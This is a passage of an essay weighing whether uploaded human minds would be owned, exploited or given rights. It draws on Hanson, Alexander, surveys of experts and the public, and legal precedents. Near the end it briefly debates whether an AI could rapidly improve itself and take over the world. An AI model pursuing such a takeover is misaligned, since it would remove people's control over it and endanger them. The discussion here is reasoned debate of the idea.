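| Large demand for emulated workers or soldiers | 10% | 60% | 6 |
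| Law and custom fail to protect them | 30% | 70% | 2.3 |
| The failure lasts more than twenty years | 20% | 60% | 3 |
| All four | 0.18% | 15% | 84 |

Demand makes the most difference in this table. If the relaxed forecaster accepted the worried one's 60% for demand and changed nothing else, her answer would rise from 0.18% to about 1.1%. Accepting his figure for whether emulation works would only double it. The numbers are invented, so this doesn't prove that demand matters most. But demand should have the widest range, because ordinary AI might make emulated workers pointless. Whether emulation works is also very uncertain, but neither forecaster's figure is unreasonable, since Schons expects it within decades and neuroscientists' median date is around 2125.

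Multiplying the probabilities of the steps can mislead. The steps affect one another. For example, a world with continuing demand for emulated soldiers is probably at war, and governments at war often suspend people's rights. A forecaster who treats the steps as independent will underestimate the total probability. The chain also leaves out other routes to a bad outcome, such as people who run captive uploads for companionship or experiments. And it fits soldiers less well than workers, because a state could recognise Joan as a citizen, give her every legal protection, and conscript her anyway.

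If emulation works, the worried forecaster's figures imply a 25% chance of lasting control over most uploads, and the relaxed forecaster's imply 0.6%. Only part of the remaining probability belongs to hopeful futures, because those require uploads to have legal recognition, secure hardware, and a dependable way to pay for electricity. If each had a 60% chance, given the ones before it, the chance of getting all three would be about 22%. Even on the worried forecaster's figures, the most likely result of working emulation is a mixture, in which some uploads live well, others are free but poor, and many sit in storage because nobody will pay to run them.

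### Some uploads or most of them

The chance that somebody abuses *some* uploads is much higher. If a million people had uploaded, and each had a one in 10,000 chance every year of a thief stealing and running her scan, there would be about a hundred thefts a year. Some abuse would be close to certain if uploading became common, so its probability depends almost entirely on whether emulation works.

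Human slavery already follows this pattern. Nearly every country has outlawed it, yet Hanson estimates that about 0.3% of the world's population, or roughly 25 million people, are enslaved today. Predictions that uploads will be enslaved and that they will be free could therefore both turn out to be right.

Because minds can be copied, most uploaded people could be free even if most running minds are captives. Suppose that 10,000 people have uploaded and each runs one copy of herself. A thief steals one scan and starts 20,000 copies. He has robbed only one uploaded person in 10,000, but two-thirds of all running minds are now captives. A low crime rate therefore wouldn't guarantee that few minds suffer. The main limit is the thief's budget. If each copy costs $10,000 a year to run, he needs $200 million a year, and he will only spend that if the copies do something valuable.

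Counting owned minds could also miss the worst cases. Scott Alexander, reviewing Hanson's book on his blog Slate Star Codex, imagines an employer who controls a worker's reward centres, the parts of the brain that make an activity feel worth doing, so that she only ever wants to do the task in front of her. Alexander thinks this is more abject than slavery, and Hanson's economic argument against slavery doesn't rule it out. She might have a contract, a wage and a legal right to leave, so a count of enslaved uploads would not include her.

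### Would anyone still want emulated workers?

Hanson's forecast depends on emulation arriving before AI that can do most human work. He expected emulation in roughly a century and human-level AI much later. He based the AI estimate on informally asking experienced researchers how far their fields had come towards human ability in the previous twenty years. They typically answered 5% to 10% of the way, and at that pace AI would take centuries to reach human level.

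Alexander objected that Hanson had set aside published surveys in which AI researchers expected human-level AI within fifty years, while accepting predicted dates for emulation from a few enthusiasts who weren't neuroscientists. He also pointed out that engineers usually build a machine for a job long before they can copy the animal that does it. Cars don't have artificial muscles, and the Wright brothers' aeroplane didn't flap its wings.

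Developments since then have supported Alexander's view. In December 2025, OpenAI reported that expert judges had compared the work of its model GPT-5.2 with that of experienced professionals on tasks from 44 occupations, and had rated the model's work as good or better in about 71% of comparisons. Companies have released stronger models in 2026, while the most celebrated emulation that year was of a fruit fly, with separate software producing its leg movements.

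The result doesn't show that AI can replace 71% of professionals. OpenAI was testing its own product, and the tasks were self-contained, with clear instructions. A real job also involves working out what the client wants and remembering what went wrong last time. But AI has until emulation arrives to improve, and that may take a century. Employers would want large numbers of emulated workers only if AI were still worse than people at a great many jobs by then, which seems unlikely unless AI progress stops or governments stop it.

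Even then, emulated workers would have to be affordable. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?*, the 2026 forum post, estimated that an early emulation would cost $20,000 to $80,000 an hour, far more than a translator like Joan would normally earn for its owner.

AI also lacks human features that employers might find inconvenient, such as a daughter to miss or a memory of having been free to resign. Alexander describes a spectrum from today's economy to one made up entirely of algorithms, with emulated workers somewhere in between. An employer who kept editing an upload until she thought only about work would spend a great deal of money to get something like the AI he could have bought instead.

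This advantage would shrink if AI systems turned out to be conscious and lawmakers gave them rights. Caviola and Saad (2025), in *Futures with Digital Minds*, surveyed 67 experts on digital minds, meaning computer systems capable of subjective experience. The median estimate was a 70% chance that machine learning systems, the kind of AI in use today, could in principle have such experience, and an 88% chance that brain simulations could. But even if AI systems gained rights, an employer who wanted workers without rights would gain nothing by switching to uploads, who would have at least as strong a claim to those rights.

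Forecasters mostly expect AI to come first. As of December 2024, 429 forecasters on the public forecasting site Metaculus collectively gave emulation a 1.5% chance of being the first route to human-level digital intelligence (*Will human brain emulation be the first successful route*). The experts Caviola and Saad surveyed gave brain simulations a median 15% chance of being the first digital minds, against 50% for machine learning systems and 20% for no digital minds ever. Emulation has a better chance on the second question because that question is about consciousness. An AI system could become as capable as a person without feeling anything, so the first conscious program might still be an emulation.

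Neither figure is the chance that human emulation will ever work, since it could come fifty years after human-level AI and still work. Some of the experts thought AI would speed up emulation, and AI already traces neurons in brain images. So AI probably makes emulation more likely while making emulated workers less useful. The experts also often mentioned a catastrophe that would prevent digital minds from ever existing, and AI could cause one.

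### Uses that AI would not replace

If AI does most jobs, the translation agency that runs forty copies of Joan is one of the less likely owners, because it would translate the pump manuals with AI and never license her scan. The uses of uploaded minds most likely to survive are those that need a particular person.

Martin's widow wants Martin, and wouldn't accept a better conversationalist in his place. A company might want its dead founder back because investors trusted her judgement. Some of these customers would settle for a convincing chatbot because it would cost far less, but others would pay for an emulation if they believed that nothing else could be the real person. This kind of demand leads to hosting fees and dependence on one company, as in *Upload*, more than to the mass labour in "Lena". It would also involve far fewer copies, because a widow would usually want only one copy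 of her husband.

Captured scans would keep their value too. No AI has been trained on the names of Joan's informants, so an intelligence service that wanted them would have to question her. It would need only a few copies for a short time. At $80,000 an hour, running one copy continuously for thirty days would cost about $58 million. That is far too much to pay for a translator, but a government could afford it if it thought a prisoner knew the location of missiles. Governments could therefore start using scans this way while emulation was still too expensive for almost anyone else.

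Armies would have less need of emulated pilots and infantry. In May 2024 the US Air Force secretary, Frank Kendall, rode in an F-16 fighter that AI was flying. But a ruler might not trust AI with his own safety, because its developers can't yet predict reliably what it will do in untested situations. He might prefer copies of a bodyguard he has known for thirty years. The staged tests that Shulman proposed for emulated soldiers would also work on AI, so this reason for preferring emulations could weaken as testing improves. Even a brief preference could last long enough for a coup, though, since a coup takes only a few loyal units on one night.

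Some people would also want a captive *because* she is a person. If Adam Smith was right that slave owners enjoyed domination for its own sake, anyone with that motive who believed that AI felt nothing would find it a poor substitute.

These considerations put the chance of demand for emulated labour large enough to involve most uploads closer to the relaxed forecaster's 10% than to the worried forecaster's 60%. They barely reduce the chance that a few uploads end up in terrible situations. Military use may be rarer than commercial use but harder to prevent, because secret services need few copies and don't disclose what they do.

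### What past cases predict

Whether law and custom would protect uploads is partly a question about history, and four precedents point in different directions.

The decline of legal slavery is the most encouraging sign. Hanson attributes it to moral disapproval, stronger states, fewer wars, better credit markets, rising wealth, automation and more complex jobs. He could think of only two trends that favour slavery: monitoring people has become easier, and so has preventing their escape. He expects slavery to keep declining if all these trends continue in the same proportions.

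For uploads, however, the two unfavourable trends would be far stronger than they have ever been for humans. An operator can read a captive's file and restore her from a backup, and she can't physically escape. Hanson also admits he can't offer much assurance that attitudes to slavery won't change when so much else does. And abolition was slow. Brazil ended slavery in 1888, more than three hundred years after traders brought the first enslaved Africans there. Even a delay of twenty calendar years would be two thousand years for an upload running at a hundred times normal speed.

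Farm animals are a much grimmer precedent. The European Union's treaties have recognised animals as sentient since 2009, and most rich countries have laws against cruelty, yet people slaughter more than 80 billion land animals for food every year. If the law treated uploads the same way, it might forbid torturing Joan for fun but let the agency own her, copy her and delete her when the work ran out.

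But unlike a pig, Joan can describe her situation in two languages, and she has a daughter who votes. Voters might also expect to become uploads one day, which would give them a selfish reason to want uploads protected. The evidence for this is slight, but Thornton, Lang and colleagues found in *Our Futures in Mind Uploading* that public awareness of uploading had stayed roughly the same while attitudes to it had become more favourable.

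A legislature could ban the sale of uploaded people but let laboratories trade in scans. American law already makes a similar distinction for human tissue. It has forbidden buying and selling organs for transplant since 1984, but companies may sell cell lines grown from patients' tissue, and one such patient, John Moore, had no property claim to the line grown from his. A ban on selling uploaded people would be weaker than it sounded, because anyone who bought a scan could start a person from it at home.

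Personal data is the best guide to what happens when a file leaks. The American company Clearview AI collected billions of photographs from the internet without asking the people in them, and sold police forces a tool for identifying faces. European regulators ordered it to stop and fined it repeatedly. When the Dutch authority fined it €30.5 million in 2024, the company replied that European law didn't apply to it. The regulators acted only after the database existed, and they had little power over a company with no offices in their countries. They would face the same difficulty with a leaked scan.

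The precedents for tissue and data are probably the best guides to the early years, because a scan starts out as a file on a company's computer and the company needs no new law to keep it there. What happens later depends on whether the public comes to regard uploads as fellow humans. The history of abolition is the better guide if it does, and the history of farming is the better guide if it doesn't.

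### What surveys say about rights

The surveys so far are mostly about AI, and their results suggest people may follow the farming precedent. *Public Skepticism about AI Consciousness* describes experiments in which 3,455 participants imagined future AI systems that looked and behaved exactly like humans, but on average still thought the systems had very little consciousness. If behaviour alone doesn't persuade people that a system is conscious, Joan's pleading may not persuade them that she is.

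Caviola and Saad asked their experts to predict public opinion ten years after the first digital mind. The median forecast was that 60% of citizens would believe digital minds exist, 50% would support basic protection from harm, and 30% would support civil rights such as self-ownership. Only one in ten experts expected a majority to support civil rights. If these forecasts are right, a large part of the public would accept that digital minds can suffer without supporting their right to own themselves.

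A survey of people's own views shows a similar pattern. For *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025), Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues asked 582 AI researchers and 825 American adults in May 2024 about AI systems that respondents were confident had subjective experience. Both groups mostly agreed that such systems should treat others well and answer for their actions, but were much less willing to grant them autonomy or civil and political rights. For an upload, the most basic right listed would be what the researchers call computing rights, which include maintenance and access to energy, an upload's equivalent of food and medicine. Among the public, 49% agreed that such systems should have these rights, as did 35% of the AI researchers.

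Anthis, Pauketat and colleagues (2024) report that in 2023, 38% of American adults supported legal rights for sentient AI, while 69% supported banning it. Someone might hold both views, thinking that sentient AI would deserve rights and therefore preferring that nobody make it. A ban that covered emulation could protect people from being scanned into captivity, but it could also leave any existing uploads in illegal data centres that inspectors would have trouble finding.

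These results probably understate the support that uploads would get, because uploads, unlike AI systems, would have grown up, had neighbours and paid taxes as humans. Caviola and Saad's experts suggested that companies would train AI systems not to ask for rights, so the public would seldom hear them ask. Uploads would be harder to train this way because they would remember having rights, though a company could choose docile people to scan. The experts also noted that if most humans eventually became digital, the distinction between human rights and digital rights would lose its importance.

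Caviola and Saad's figures on public opinion also assume that the first digital mind is a machine learning system created by 2040. They recruited their 67 experts largely through research groups and professional networks interested in the subject, so these experts may take digital minds more seriously than others would. Under the same assumption, the experts expected companies to produce 65% of digital minds and governments 15%. If uploads followed that pattern, more would start under commercial control than military control. The experts' median answer on how digital minds would fare overall was slightly positive, though about 20% expected more suffering than happiness.

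### Forecasts nobody was asked for

Neither Caviola and Saad nor Dreksler and colleagues asked how likely it is that anyone will own uploads or send them to war. In a passage that Slate Star Codex quotes, Hanson writes that he expects his analysis to usefully inform at least 30% of future situations if his key assumptions hold, and at least 10% without assuming them. These percentages describe how useful he thinks his book will be, not how many ems will be slaves. He expects slavery to be rare even if the book is right. Because both figures are minimums, dividing 10 by 30 doesn't give the probability he assigns to his assumptions.

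Caplan's prediction that most ems would be slaves is also conditional on ems arriving. In his first critique of the book, he calls the arrival of Hanson's age of em "astronomically unlikely", so his overall probability of em slavery must be tiny. Quoting only his prediction about slavery would make him sound far more worried about the future than he is.

Forecasts about whole societies a century ahead have a poor record. Hanson's example of a good one is by John Watkins, an engineer who in 1900 described life a hundred years later. Alexander checked Watkins's 28 predictions and thought only eight were even somewhat correct. Watkins foresaw cameras that could send pictures around the world, but he also expected strawberries the size of apples and an alphabet without C, X or Q. He did best when he extended existing technology, and much worse when he described how people would live. Predictions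 about who will own uploads are also about how people will live, which is a reason to distrust both the 0.18% and 15% figures.

### Why stories favour disaster

Without good forecasts, people tend to rely on stories. Most well-known stories about uploading go badly, partly because writers need conflict and partly because audiences and critics pass on the ones that frightened them.

Adding detail to a story makes it feel more likely, even though it makes the events less likely. In 1982 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked one group of professional forecasters how likely the United States and the Soviet Union were to break off diplomatic relations the following year. They asked another group how likely it was that the Soviet Union would invade Poland *and* the two countries would break off relations. The second event can't be more probable, because it includes the first,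 but the second group's estimates were about three times as high. The invasion gave them a reason for the break. In *Pantheon*'s upload arms race, each betrayal likewise makes the next one easier to believe while making the whole sequence less probable.

Novelists like to write about disasters, which is a good reason to give their stories little weight but not a reason to think that disaster is unlikely. H. G. Wells described atomic bombs destroying cities in a 1914 novel, and atomic bombs destroyed Hiroshima and Nagasaki in 1945.

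Hanson himself seems to make this mistake about AI. He rejects the idea that one AI system could rapidly improve itself and take over the world, partly because it sounds to him like a "super-villain comic book plot". Alexander replied that, without the mockery, the idea is only that some group builds an AI that could improve its own code, and its abilities then grow very fast. He thought this no stranger than Hanson's own prediction that civilisation could pass from humans to ems within a year or two. How likely either scenario is depends on the technology, not on whether it resembles a comic book.

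Fiction also tends to feature disasters that look good on screen. A thousand years in a simulated cabin makes a better ending than a widow missing a hosting payment, or a legislature delaying a vote on uploads' rights to pass a budget. Someone who learned about uploading only from television would watch for torturers but might not read the terms they were agreeing to.
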